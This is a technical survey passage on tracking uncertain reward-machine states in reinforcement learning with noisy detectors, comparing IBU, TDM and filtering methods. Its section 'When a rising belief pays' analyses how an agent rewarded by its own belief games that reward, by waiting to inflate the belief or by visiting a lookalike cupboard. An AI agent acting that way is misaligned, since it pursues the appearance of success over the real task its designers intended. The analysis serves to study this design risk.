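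Working at this scale means giving up the careful probabilities. When the robot sees the same object twice, the program keeps the higher of the two confidence scores, so later looks can never lower the confidence in a false detection. In most of the failures, the robot did not find an object, which Salanova and colleagues attribute mainly to perception. Combining such a graph with the odds update from the start of this section seems an obvious improvement if somebody has measured the VLM's error rates. When nobody has a model of the errors, *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) offers an alternative whose probabilistic guarantees need no assumptions about the sensor or its noise.

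### Instructions that leave the proposition open

People often give instructions that don't specify which propositions matter. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that was asked to find "the barrel with the hazardous content". The robot's map showed three possible barrels. One turned out not to be a barrel, and tarps covered the other two. The robot pulled off the tarps, read the signs underneath and found the dangerous chemicals.

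After each observation, a language model writes down what is confirmed, what is suspected, what has been ruled out and what still needs to be found out, then chooses the next action. This text takes the place of a probability distribution, which would be unmanageable when the relevant categories aren't known in advance.

The robot completed 13 of 15 tasks (86.7%) in three real environments, compared with 14 (93.3%) when it had step-by-step instructions. A version that trusted its first map search without checking the result completed 3 (20%). Checking took nearly twice as many actions as following the instructions. The robot attempted each task only once, so the one-task difference means little, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 13 successes and 3.

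The written record doesn't include error rates, so the robot cannot calculate whether looking again is worthwhile, and it can keep a mistaken interpretation no matter how many accurate observations it makes. For example, when someone asked for something to carry a robot outside, the system offered a packing box instead of a cart.

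## Tracking progress from uncertain labels

An agent that has a probability for each proposition still has to estimate its progress through the task. It needs $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each machine state given its observations and actions so far. In 2024, Li and colleagues compared three ways to estimate these probabilities.

*Naive* tracking takes the most likely label at each step and runs the machine on it:

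$$\hat{u}_t = \delta_u(\hat{u}_{t-1}, \hat{L}_t).$$

This is the method that lost track of the coffee after one missed detection. It outputs a single machine state without indicating how uncertain that state is.

*Independent Belief Updating* (IBU) keeps a probability $b_t(u)$ for every machine state. The detector supplies a probability $p_t(\sigma)$ for each possible label $\sigma$, and the update is

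$$b_t(u) = \sum_{u'} b_{t-1}(u') \sum_{\sigma \,:\, \delta_u(u', \sigma) = u} p_t(\sigma).$$

The agent takes every state the machine might have been in and every label that might hold now, works out which state the machine would move to, and adds up the probabilities for each resulting state. A Neural Reward Machine does the same calculation. The update treats the labels at different steps as independent, which is often false.

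*Temporal Dependency Modelling* (TDM) predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, $b_t = f_\theta(h_t)$. In their larger environments, Li and colleagues used a recurrent network for $f_\theta$ and trained it on recorded episodes in which they knew the true machine state at every step. The usual training loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$.

### Digging twice in the same place

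Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with the *Gold Mining* problem. A robot on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. It detects its position and the depot without error, but it cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Its detector gives each cell a fixed probability of containing gold. Four cells on the right edge contain gold. Two cells closer to the depot contain pyrite, and the detector gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

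With Naive tracking, the robot's estimated state becomes "has gold" after a single dig at the 0.6 cell, and the robot can then leave for the depot with a worthless rock.

With IBU, the trouble comes from repeated digging. At the 0.3 cell, the belief that the robot has gold after $k$ digs is

$$1 - 0.7^k,$$

which is 0.30 after one dig, 0.51 after two, 0.66 after three and 0.97 after ten. But the contents of the cell don't change, so either every dig there yields gold or none does. Given what the robot knows, the probability should stay at 0.3 however often it digs.

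The formula would be correct for a cell that yields gold at random on 30% of digs. Li and colleagues trace IBU partly to the work of Ding and colleagues, whose robot finds a new, independent label on every visit to a region. The update is exact under that assumption, but it fails for facts that stay the same.

An easy repair for Gold Mining is to update the belief only on the first dig in each cell. Li and colleagues used this rule as TDM in this problem, without a network. A robot that digs ten times at the 0.3 cell and once at the 0.6 cell then has a belief of $1 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.72$. The rule needs no true labels, but it needs a way to recognize when two observations concern the same fact. This is trivial on a grid but hard with camera images, where similar views may or may not show the same object.

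In the Kitchen environment, IBU's belief that the chores are done grows even if the robot does nothing useful. Each of the three chores has a one in three chance of being done already, but after $t$ steps outside the kitchen, IBU gives it a probability of $1 - (2/3)^t$. After ten steps that is 98% for each chore and 95% for all three together, while the correct figures are still 33% and 4%.

### Standing still at the coffee machine

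Parac and colleagues give a similar example for the coffee detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. The agent steps onto cell (3, 6), the detector fires, and the belief in $u_1$ ("has coffee") rises to 0.65. The agent then pushes against the wall twice without moving, and the detector fires each time. IBU raises the belief to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

Parac and colleagues object that the agent has learned nothing new by standing still. Whether they are right depends on whether the detector's errors recur, as with repeated looks at a cell on a map. If the errors recur, the second and third detections add no information. If they are independent, the belief should rise *faster* than it does under IBU. The table compares IBU with the correct probability in both cases, using the odds calculation for repeated looks and a prior of 2/108.

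| Readings at the same cell | IBU | Correct if each reading errs independently | Correct if errors always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| fires twice | 0.88 | 0.995 | 0.65 |
| fires three times | 0.96 | 0.9999 | 0.65 |
| fires, then stays silent | 0.65 | 0.02 | (cannot happen) |

After the first reading, IBU is wrong in both cases because it assumes that the truth about the cell is independent from step to step, as if the coffee machine might appear and disappear while the agent stands there. Multiplying the odds instead assumes that the detector's errors are independent, given one fixed truth about the cell.

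The last row matters most in practice. With independent errors, an agent could check a suspicious detection by waiting one step. A silent reading would then exactly cancel the first one and return the belief to the prior of 2/108. Under IBU the belief stays at 0.65, so the agent gains nothing by checking.

### Which methods could be right in principle

Some of these failures come from a poor detector and others from the tracking method. To separate them, Li and colleagues call a method *consistent* if, with some detector, it produces exactly $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ after every possible history.

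| Method | What the detector outputs | Consistent if fully observable | Consistent if partially observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | one label | yes | no |
| IBU | a probability for each label | yes | no |
| TDM | a probability for each machine state | yes | yes |

In a fully observable environment, the history determines the true label at every step. An ideal detector can therefore output that label with certainty, and both Naive and IBU then follow the machine exactly. This guarantee is weak because it assumes an ideal detector. IBU is consistent in Gold Mining, which is fully observable, but it still goes badly wrong with the robot's actual detector.

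TDM is consistent everywhere, almost trivially, because the ideal detector outputs $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ and TDM passes that output on unchanged. The whole difficulty lies in the detector, and the definition does not indicate how hard that detector is to train.

In the counterexample for naive tracking, the world is in one of two states with equal probability and stays there for the whole episode. Proposition $A$ is true in the first state and false in the second. The machine starts in $u_0$, moves to $u_1$ when $A$ is true, and never leaves $u_1$. If every observation is blank, the correct belief after the first label assigns probability 0.5 to each machine state. Naive tracking has to assign all the probability to one machine state, so no detector can make its belief correct.

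IBU handles this example correctly only if the detector gives $A$ a probability of 0.5 at the first step and 0 at every later step, because another 0.5 would raise the belief in $u_1$ to 0.75. A well-calibrated detector would keep outputting 0.5, so IBU's belief would be wrong even though the detector's probability is right at each step.

A small change defeats IBU with any detector. Let each observation be blank with probability one half and otherwise reveal which state the world is in. Suppose the agent gets two blanks and then an observation that reveals the second state:

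| Observations so far | Correct probability of $u_1$ | IBU's probability of $u_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| blank, blank | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| blank, blank, "second state" | 0 | at least 0.5 |

(The published version has only one blank. It needs two, because the first label describes the step between the first two observations.)

The last observation proves that $A$ was false all along, so the machine never left $u_0$. But IBU can move probability only along the machine's transitions, and none leads out of $u_1$. The 0.5 already on $u_1$ therefore stays there, whatever the detector outputs at the third step.

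IBU therefore cannot use late evidence about an earlier step, and such evidence is common. In Traffic Light, for example, the car can reverse through the junction without seeing the light. The light goes from green to yellow to red, and yellow lasts exactly one step. If the car turns round at once and sees yellow, the light must have been green when it crossed, so the car did not run a red light. IBU still leaves the probability of a violation unchanged.

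### Accuracy on fixed episodes

Li and colleagues also measured how accurate the three beliefs are. In each environment, they ran every method on the same 100 test episodes from an agent that acted at random, and scored each method by the average log probability it gave the true machine state at each step. Naive tracking gives the true state a probability of 0 whenever it is wrong, which would make its score minus infinity, so they set a minimum score of $\ln 0.01 \approx -4.6$ per step. TDM was more accurate than both alternatives in every environment.

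For example, suppose the Kitchen robot has spent ten steps outside. The correct belief, which gives each chore a one-in-three chance of being done, scores −1.9 on average. Naive tracking assumes that no chore is done, which is true in 30% of episodes, and scores −3.2. IBU is nearly certain that all three are done, which is true in 4% of episodes, and scores −4.3. Although IBU tracks probabilities, it scores worse than Naive tracking's simple guess because those probabilities have drifted so far from the correct ones.

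Using fixed episodes makes the comparison fair, since no method can affect which situations it is tested on. It also makes the test harder than real use in one respect. In the Colour Matching environment, where a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour, only TDM estimated the machine state well on the random episodes, yet agents learned the task with all three methods. Li and colleagues explain that most of the uncertainty arises when the car is near the threshold distance for touching a pillar, and a trained agent can drive closer.

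In another respect the test favours TDM, because the test episodes came from the same random behaviour as its training data. The correct $\Pr(u_t \mid h_t)$ doesn't depend on the agent's policy, since the history already includes the actions. But a network trained on random behaviour may be inaccurate on the long, purposeful histories that a trained agent produces.

### What the third method costs

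TDM needs the true machine state at every step of its training episodes. A designer can compute these states from true labels, but getting those labels in practice takes a simulator or a lot of human labelling. Li and colleagues used the same 2,000 episodes per environment for all three methods, so TDM did not need more data than Naive or IBU. Unlike TDM, though, those two methods can also run on a detector that somebody else has trained, such as a VLM.

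The trained network also works for only one reward machine. A network that predicts the machine states for "fetch coffee" is useless for "fetch coffee and mail" and "never spill coffee", though a coffee detector works for all three. If the designer has kept the true labels, they can recompute the machine states for a new task and retrain without labelling anything new, but the old episodes may not contain what the new task requires. Li and colleagues warn that some machine transitions may be too rare in the data for the network to learn, and that relying on TDM could then lead to poor outcomes. An agent that acts at random, for example, will seldom finish a task with five stages, so the network would have few examples of the last stages.

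For Colour Matching, Li and colleagues found a design that works well with limited data. The network first predicts the propositions at each step and then combines those predictions with the observations to predict the machine state. This lets it learn from both the proposition labels and the machine states.

### When the independent update does little harm

Parac and colleagues used IBU while acknowledging that it overestimates beliefs when the agent revisits a place. They note that TDM would need perfect labels, which their setting rules out, and they report that the overestimation had "minimal practical impact" in their experiments. Their agents solved most of the tasks, even with noisy detectors, though several features of those tasks probably helped.

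The most important difference is the size of the probabilities. In Gold Mining and the Kitchen, the detector outputs about 0.3 at every step and never gets more information, so the belief passes one half after two steps. The coffee detector is silent on most steps, and each silent step adds almost nothing to the belief. At the noisiest setting in the main experiments (80% sensor confidence), the probability of coffee after a silent reading is about 0.00009. Over a full episode of 500 silent steps, IBU would raise the belief to only about 4%.

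Repeated false alarms were probably rare too. If the simulated sensor's errors are independent between readings, as its description suggests, a false alarm at this setting occurs on about one coffee-free step in 200, and the next reading in the same cell has the same chance of being a false alarm. The agent that raises its belief that it has coffee by standing still would then almost always be at a real coffee machine.

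In the main experiments, only the detectors for the first item or items of each task were noisy. For example, the agent could be wrong about having coffee, but it recognized the office and the decorations perfectly. The agents also knew for certain when the environment had ended an episode and whether they had succeeded, so a machine whose beliefs kept disagreeing with the outcomes would be replaced. In the other environment, WaterWorld, the agent has to touch coloured balls in a set order, and the balls keep moving, so it rarely meets the same situation twice.

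In the same paper, the problem appears to return when these conditions fail. When Parac and colleagues made three detectors noisy at once, the belief that the task was finished gradually rose until it ended episodes early. When they replaced the random sensors with trained classifiers, the agents did poorly. A classifier gives the same output for the same observation, so its mistakes recur on every visit to a cell. These classifiers were also inaccurate in general, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

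The comparison with a hand-written machine cannot show how much harm IBU does, because both agents used IBU and any harm would have affected both. Showing that the harm is small would require a third agent with the same detectors and a correct belief.

Later results from some of the same researchers suggest that it can be large. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, used a VLM as the detector for a simulated robot arm that handles a drawer, a window, their locks and a cube. They trained policies on three kinds of estimated machine state and on the true labels. These are the shares of successful episodes:

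| Task | Naive | IBU | New filter | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and the window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

IBU did no better than Naive tracking on any of the four tasks. In two other environments, where the VLM was much more accurate, the choice of method made almost no difference.

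### Correcting the belief with fewer labels

The new filter of Parac, Ardon and colleagues avoids some of IBU's faults without needing true machine states for training. It updates the belief by

$$b_t(u') \;\propto\; \sum_u b_{t-1}(u) \sum_{L \,:\, \delta_u(u, L) = u'} P(L \mid u)\, P(\hat{L}_t \mid L),$$

where $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The term $P(\hat{L}_t \mid L)$ is the probability of the detected label if the true label is $L$, which follows from the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each proposition. The term $P(L \mid u)$ describes which labels to expect in each machine state.

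The second term lets new evidence count against a machine state that the agent already believes in. Suppose the robot is equally unsure whether it has unlocked a drawer ($u_1$) or not ($u_0$). The drawer never locks itself, and the lock detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. If the detector now indicates a locked drawer, and we ignore the small chance that the robot unlocked it at this very step, the new belief in $u_1$ is

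$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1.$$

Under IBU it would stay at 0.5 or above, for the same reason as in the counterexample.

The filter also uses links between propositions. A drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a stray detection of "open" cannot complete the task while the drawer is locked. The filter seems to have relied heavily on such links in the experiments. The VLM detected a fully open window in only 40% of the frames that showed one, and its figures imply that it also did so in about 30% of the frames that didn't, so a single detection was very weak evidence that the window was fully open. Its judgements about the locks, however, were 97% to 98% accurate. The filter had the most trouble with the closing and locking task, which Parac, Ardon and colleagues attribute to the VLM not reliably recognizing a closed drawer and window.

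This filter still requires some true labels, because Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the error rates from a small set of labelled episodes. It also assumes that the detector's errors are independent across steps given the true label, which is doubtful when a VLM labels nearly identical frames. In the robot-arm data, the VLM labelled only every tenth frame and the program interpolated the rest, so the filter could count one mistake as about ten separate observations.

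Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, also use links between propositions, but within a single image. They first multiply the VLM's probabilities as if the propositions were independent, then discard every combination that the task rules out and rescale the rest. Suppose a VLM gives "the milk is on the top shelf" a probability of 0.6 and "the milk is on the bottom shelf" 0.5:

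| Combination | Product | After discarding the impossible case |
|---|---|---|
| top shelf only | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| bottom shelf only | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| neither | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| both | 0.30 | 0 |

The planner then receives the smallest set of combinations whose total probability reaches a chosen level. At a level of 0.9, that set contains all three remaining cases. The method can combine a new image with a prior from earlier ones, but it does not model mistakes that persist from one image to the next.

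Errors that repeat over time are an old problem in tracking the position of vehicles and robots. *Kalman filters*, the standard tool there, combine estimates on the assumption that their errors are independent. If two robots hold the same estimate and one sends it to the other, the filter halves the variance without any new measurement. *State Estimation* (2026) warns that the harm from ignoring such correlation ranges from negligible to disastrous. One remedy it covers is the split covariance intersection filter, which separates error that may be shared from error that is independent and combines the shared part cautiously.

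That filter works on estimates such as positions rather than probabilities of machine states, but the idea of splitting the error applies to both. A designer could add a hidden variable to the belief for whether an object fools the detector, and keep it fixed while the agent looks at that object. Repeated detections would then raise the belief only up to a limit, as in the example where half of the false alarms came from lookalikes. The designer would still need labelled episodes to estimate how often errors repeat, though probably far fewer than TDM needs. There still seems to be no method that learns this rate from unlabelled experience alone.

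## Training a policy on an uncertain machine state

When labels are noisy, a policy can receive the whole belief $b_t$ over machine states, as a list of probabilities, instead of the single state it would receive with perfect labels. For example, after one coffee detection, the Coffee agent's belief over $u_0$, $u_1$, $u_A$ and $u_R$ is about $(0.35, 0.65, 0, 0)$. The policy becomes $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, b_t)$. When the machine state is certain, one entry of $b_t$ is 1.

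### From belief to action

In 2024, Li and colleagues separated estimation from decision-making. At each step, the detector processes the new observation, the tracking method updates the belief $b_t$, and the policy chooses an action. The policy network takes the current observation and the belief as input, and a recurrent layer retains information from earlier steps. Parac and colleagues leave out the recurrent layer, which is simpler but can lose information because the belief covers only the machine state. For example, a mining robot that is 60% sure it has gold should dig somewhere new, but its belief doesn't include where it has already dug. Li and colleagues gave that robot six extra inputs to record where it has dug.

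Training uses the true rewards to update the policy, but the policy never receives them as input. In Traffic Light, for example, the simulator penalizes the car for running a red light even if the car could not detect the light.

This arrangement lets a policy learn how much reward to expect at each belief. Suppose the tracking method outputs a 0.96 belief that the agent has coffee when the agent actually has it only 65% of the time. Deliveries at that belief earn 0.65 on average, so the agent learns to expect that reward. A miscalibrated belief therefore does little harm by itself, but the harm is greater when situations that call for different actions produce the same belief.

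### Three environments

| | Traffic Light | Kitchen | Colour Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fetch a package by road and bring it home without running a red light | Make sure three chores are done, then leave the house | Touch only the pillar of the named colour, then enter a portal |
| What is uncertain | The light's colour when the car reverses | Which chores are done, until the robot enters the kitchen | Whether the car is close enough to count as touching a pillar |
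| Rewards | 1 for the package and 1 for getting home, with a penalty at home for running a red light | 1 for leaving a clean house, −0.05 for opening the kitchen door and for each chore | 1 for the right pillar and 1 for the portal, −0.2 for a wrong pillar |

Li and colleagues used the detectors they had trained on 2,000 random episodes per environment and trained each policy eight times with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. They compared the three tracking methods with an oracle agent, which received the true labels, and a memory-only agent, which had a recurrent network but no reward machine.

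| Agent | Traffic Light | Kitchen | Colour Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| TDM | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| IBU | succeeds | stays outside the kitchen | succeeds |
| Naive | often reverses through red lights | succeeds | succeeds |
| Memory only | little progress | little progress | little progress |

The Naive agent kept running red lights even though it received the true penalties. Li and colleagues attribute this to its estimate, which cannot represent uncertainty about a violation. The delay before the penalty probably makes this worse. With TDM or IBU, the estimated probability of a violation rises while the car reverses through the junction, so the predicted return falls at that point and the learning algorithm can link the drop to reversing. With Naive tracking, the estimate stays at "no violation", and the penalty arrives much later,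 when the car gets home. The recurrent layer could in principle connect the violation to the penalty, but training propagated gradients back through only four steps at a time. The agent also had an incentive to hurry, because a discount factor of 0.97 makes a reward worth 26% less if it arrives ten steps later.

The IBU agent's failure in the Kitchen is just as puzzling, because the true rewards give it a large incentive to go in. All three chores are already done in only 1 episode in 27, so leaving at once earns about 0.04 on average. Going in earns about 0.85 before discounting, after penalties of 0.05 for the door and 0.10 for an average of two chores. Li and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to go in, since its belief that the chores are done rises towards 1 while it waits outside. A policy that ignored this belief could learn that going in earns more. However, a belief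 that rises in the same way whatever the state of the kitchen gives the agent almost no information, so it faces much the same problem as the memory-only agent, which also failed.

Naive tracking worked in the Kitchen because each chore was more likely to be undone than done. If each were done with probability 2/3 instead, the thresholded labels would be "done" from the first step, and all of them would be correct in only 30% of episodes. In the other episodes, the agent would have a misleading estimate when it had to decide whether to look. Changing such a probability is an easy way to test whether good behaviour depends on luck.

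### Why Colour Matching forgives errors

The Colour Matching detectors are unsure mainly near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and a trained car can avoid that distance. Moving a little closer to the correct pillar reduces the discounted return by almost nothing, because the discount factor is 0.999.

This is possible when the agent can control how uncertain the detector is and the task doesn't reward it for staying where the detector is weak. Traffic Light doesn't meet the second condition, because the fastest route goes through the junction in reverse. A designer can sometimes change this, for example by fitting a rear camera or making reversing slower.

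### Recognizing a fault from behaviour

These failures look quite different from one another, so watching a few episodes can narrow down the cause before anyone examines the belief itself.

| Behaviour | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent prefers places the detector can't see, and breaks more rules there | Thresholding turns "probably not" into "no" | Count violations separately for events in view and out of view |
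| It moves to the next stage after one weak detection | Thresholding turns "probably" into "yes" | Compare success after weak and strong detections |
| It waits, or repeats an action that has no further effect | The tracker counts one fact many times | Hold the agent still where nothing can change, and see whether the belief keeps climbing |
| Episodes stop before the task is finished | Belief in the terminal states has built up | Compare that belief with the true outcome |
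| It makes no progress at all | The rewards are too rare, or the belief is uninformative | Train the same policy with true labels |

An agent with a sound belief about the machine state tends to seek out information. The TDM agents dug in several different cells, faced the traffic light and waited for green, and went into the kitchen to see which chores remained.

### What newer experiments add

In *RM-VLM* (2026), Parac and Ardon measured how a policy's success falls as label noise rises. Their GeoGrid environment is an 8 by 8 grid with a triangle and a circle in each of three colours. In the Logic task, the agent must visit all six objects, with red before blue and blue before green. In the Safety task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and avoid triangles. Parac and Ardon flipped each proposition with a fixed probability, in the training data and during testing.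 The last three columns show the share of successful episodes. "Filter" is their tracking method from the previous section.

| Task | Flip rate | Episodes where Naive tracking goes wrong | Naive | IBU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic | 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Logic | 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Safety | 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
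| Safety | 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety | 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

At the two lower noise levels in Logic, the Naive agent's success rate was almost exactly the share of episodes in which its tracking stayed correct. It evidently learned few ways to recover from a wrong estimate.

IBU collapses in Logic because Parac and Ardon gave it a flat prior, which spreads the belief over many machine states. If "flat" means even odds for each proposition, then when a detector with a 2% error rate reports no red object, IBU still assigns a 2% chance that the agent is on one. If the detector reports none for 47 steps, the average length of their recorded episodes, the chance that the agent has been on a red object at least once reaches 61%. The agent was on a red object in 5.5% of frames, and using that frequency as the prior would lower the 61% to about 5%. A designer who uses IBU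 should therefore measure how often each proposition is true and use that as the prior.

The filter also needs error rates, and wrong ones can prevent the policy from learning. At a flip rate of 2% in Logic, assuming half or twice the true rate made almost no difference. At 5%, assuming half the true rate gave a success rate of 0.54, but assuming twice the true rate reduced it to zero because the belief became too vague to learn from.

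The choice of learning algorithm can matter as much as the tracking. In the robot-arm task of closing and locking a drawer and a window, the main algorithm reached a success rate of 0.53 with the filter. A second algorithm reached 0.92 with the same data and the same labels from the vision-language model. On the two tasks involving a cube, the second algorithm did worse, reaching 0.61 and 0.47 compared with the main algorithm's 0.87 and 0.73. A low score with noisy labels therefore doesn't show that the labels are the main problem.

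### Computing the reward from the belief

If no true reward is available, the agent can compute an expected reward from its belief. Parac and colleagues do this for machines that pay 1 on entering $u_A$, −1 on entering $u_R$ and 0 otherwise. (The Coffee machine described earlier paid 0 for failure.) Let $L_t$ be the uncertain label that takes the belief from $b_t$ to $b_{t+1}$. Only moves out of non-terminal states can earn anything, so the expected reward is

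$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{u \notin \{u_A, u_R\}} b_t(u)\,\big[\Pr(\delta_u(u, L_t) = u_A) - \Pr(\delta_u(u, L_t) = u_R)\big].$$

Under IBU, the probability of $u_A$ after the step is the probability it already had, plus whatever flows in from the non-terminal states:

$$b_{t+1}(u_A) = b_t(u_A) + \sum_{u \notin \{u_A, u_R\}} b_t(u)\,\Pr(\delta_u(u, L_t) = u_A).$$

The sum on the right is the positive part of $\tilde r_t$, so that part equals the rise in $b(u_A)$. The same argument for $u_R$ gives

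$$\tilde r_t = \big[b_{t+1}(u_A) - b_t(u_A)\big] - \big[b_{t+1}(u_R) - b_t(u_R)\big].$$

Suppose the Coffee agent is 65% sure that it has coffee and reaches an office that it recognizes perfectly. Its belief in $u_A$ rises from 0 to 0.65, so it receives a reward of 0.65. Over a whole episode the intermediate beliefs cancel, and the undiscounted total is the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. If those beliefs are right on average over the policy's episodes, this total equals the true reward in expectation. Otherwise, the agent learns to finish episodes with a high belief in success, whether or not it has succeeded.

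The result depends on a property of IBU, which never moves probability out of a terminal state. Parac and Ardon's filter can lower a belief when new evidence contradicts it. Their reward machines can also contain loops, so the machine state alone doesn't determine how much reward the agent has earned. For example, a robot that delivers coffee all day returns to $u_0$ after every delivery. Parac and Ardon therefore also track $\alpha_t(u)$, the expected total reward so far if the machine is now in state $u$, and pay the change in the overall expectation:

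$$\tilde r_t = \sum_u b_t(u)\,\alpha_t(u) - \sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\,\alpha_{t-1}(u).$$

In this version, the agent loses reward when the belief that a task is complete falls. If the belief rises to 0.65 and then falls to 0.02, the agent receives 0.65 and then loses 0.63. When the belief is certain at every step, the formula gives the machine's ordinary rewards.

### Shaping the reward

A reward that comes only at the end of a task is hard to learn from. *Potential-based shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi$, called its potential, and each step adds to the reward $\gamma$ times the new state's potential, minus the old state's potential. Over an episode these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the agent can't gain extra reward by moving back and forth.

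With an uncertain machine state, Parac and colleagues use the expected potential:

$$\tilde\Phi(b) = \sum_u b(u)\,\Phi(u), \qquad \text{added reward} = \gamma\,\tilde\Phi(b_{t+1}) - \tilde\Phi(b_t).$$

They set $\Phi(u)$ to the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path from $u$ to $u_A$. The Coffee machine has four states, and both $u_0$ and $u_1$ can reach $u_A$ in one transition, so $\Phi(u_0) = \Phi(u_1) = 3$ and $\Phi(u_A) = 4$. In their example, the belief moves from certainty in $u_0$ to an even split between $u_1$ and $u_A$, with $\gamma = 0.9$:

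$$0.9 \times (0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4) - 3 = 3.15 - 3 = 0.15.$$

The belief in $u_A$ has also risen by 0.5, so the total reward for the step is 0.65.

In the example, the one-step path from $u_0$ to $u_A$ exists only because the machine allows for coffee and office in the same cell. Because of this path, shaping adds $0.9 \times 3 - 3 = -0.3$ both for fetching coffee and for staying in $u_0$, so it does not encourage the agent to fetch coffee. If the designer rules out the shared cell, the shortest path from $u_0$ has two transitions and $\Phi(u_0)$ falls to 2. Shaping then adds 0.7 for fetching coffee and −0.2 for staying in $u_0$.

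The failure state $u_R$ is infinitely far from $u_A$, and Parac and colleagues replace this distance with a large number. If that number is 1,000, moving just 1% of the belief from $u_0$ to $u_R$ would incur a penalty of about 9, far more than the reward for completing the task. Penalties caused by noise in the decoration detector would then outweigh every other signal.

A wrong belief does much less harm in shaping, where it mostly slows training, than in the reward, where it changes what the agent is trying to do. The belief is a function of the history, so adding $\gamma\tilde\Phi(b_{t+1}) - \tilde\Phi(b_t)$ to the true rewards leaves the best policy unchanged even when the belief is wrong. (This requires the potential to be 0 once an episode has ended. Parac and Ardon give terminal machine states a value of 0, whereas $u_A$ has a potential of 4 in the example above.) A designer who has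 the true rewards should therefore use them, and use the belief only for shaping.

In the Coffee task, shaping sped up learning and slightly raised the final return. But shaping by machine state can't help an agent that never triggers a transition. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues also tested rewards for progress toward making the next proposition true, which the agent learned to estimate from recorded episodes. On the Safety task in their version of GeoGrid, the average return was 0.23 without shaping, 0.97 with shaping by machine state and 1.00 with the progress rewards. In a simulated robot task with drawers and boxes, only the agent with progress rewards learned anything, because random movements almost never opened a drawer or lifted a box.

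### When a rising belief pays

An agent rewarded for increases in its own belief can gain reward from errors in that belief. For example, suppose the coffee detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99, the office detector is perfect, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent uses IBU, and the coffee detector has just fired. When the agent reaches the office, it will receive its belief in $u_1$ as a reward, and it can raise that belief by standing still first. The values in the table are for a detector that repeats the same reading every time.

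| Readings before leaving | Belief that it has coffee | Value of the reward after the delay | True chance that it has coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.65 |

A fifth reading is no longer worth the delay. The agent therefore wastes three steps to raise its computed reward by almost half without changing its true chance of success.

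Three wasted steps are a small loss, but a lookalike causes a much larger one. Suppose a brown cupboard always sets off the coffee detector, and going there instead of to the real machine shortens the trip by 15 steps. The cupboard route then earns 16% more computed reward but no true reward. An agent that observes its position and trains on true rewards would soon stop going to the cupboard, however high its belief was, while an agent that trains on its own belief has no reason to stop.

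Better tracking solves only part of this problem. A filter that treats repeated errors as independent raises the belief at the cupboard even faster. A tracker that allows for recurring errors removes most of what the agent gains by standing still, but the cupboard still looks as good as the real machine and is closer. A detector that is well calibrated on average over all the places an agent could visit doesn't prevent this either, because the learning algorithm steers the agent towards the places where the belief is too high.

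Published experiments show little sign of serious harm, though they were not designed to look for it. In the noisiest of Parac and colleagues' main Coffee experiments, one detection gives a belief of 0.80. By the same calculation, the best plan is to wait for two more detections, which raises the computed reward to 0.97 but lowers the agent's true discounted reward by about 2%. In their simulation, an agent that waits like this is almost always at a real coffee machine.

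Most of the *RM-VLM* policies learned from fixed recordings, so they couldn't find new errors during training, though they could still favour errors already in the data. Parac and Ardon also tested each policy at intervals during training and kept the version that performed best. This selection uses true outcomes, so a designer without them couldn't do it.

### When memory alone is enough

A recurrent policy with no reward machine failed in most of these comparisons, but it sometimes succeeds. Parac and colleagues gave such a policy the noisy labels along with the observations. In WaterWorld, it eventually learned to touch a red, a green and a blue ball when the only rule was red before green. It learned much more slowly than the agents with reward machines when all three had to come in a fixed order, and it made no progress when the order had four colours. It never reliably solved the OfficeWorld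 tasks, even without noise.

The number of acceptable orders probably explains part of this pattern. Three of the six possible orders satisfy "red before green", one of the six satisfies the full order, and one of the 24 possible orders of four satisfies the longest task. Chance successes therefore become rarer, and the recurrent network can learn only from them. The machine agents also had shaping, which rewarded partial progress.

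Some of the other comparisons are less decisive than they look. Li and colleagues trained their memory-only agent with the same four-step limit as the others, which makes it hard to learn to remember anything for longer. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, one recurrent agent had to learn its reward function from recordings that contained few successes. In the grid world, the learned function gave nearly every episode a reward close to zero, so even a perfect memory would not have helped. In *RM-VLM*, the agent with a machine scored 1.00 on visiting three triangles in order, while the three comparison agents scored at most 0.31. These agents differed from it in more than memory, since two learned from a vision-language model's judgement of the whole task and the third imitated recorded behaviour.

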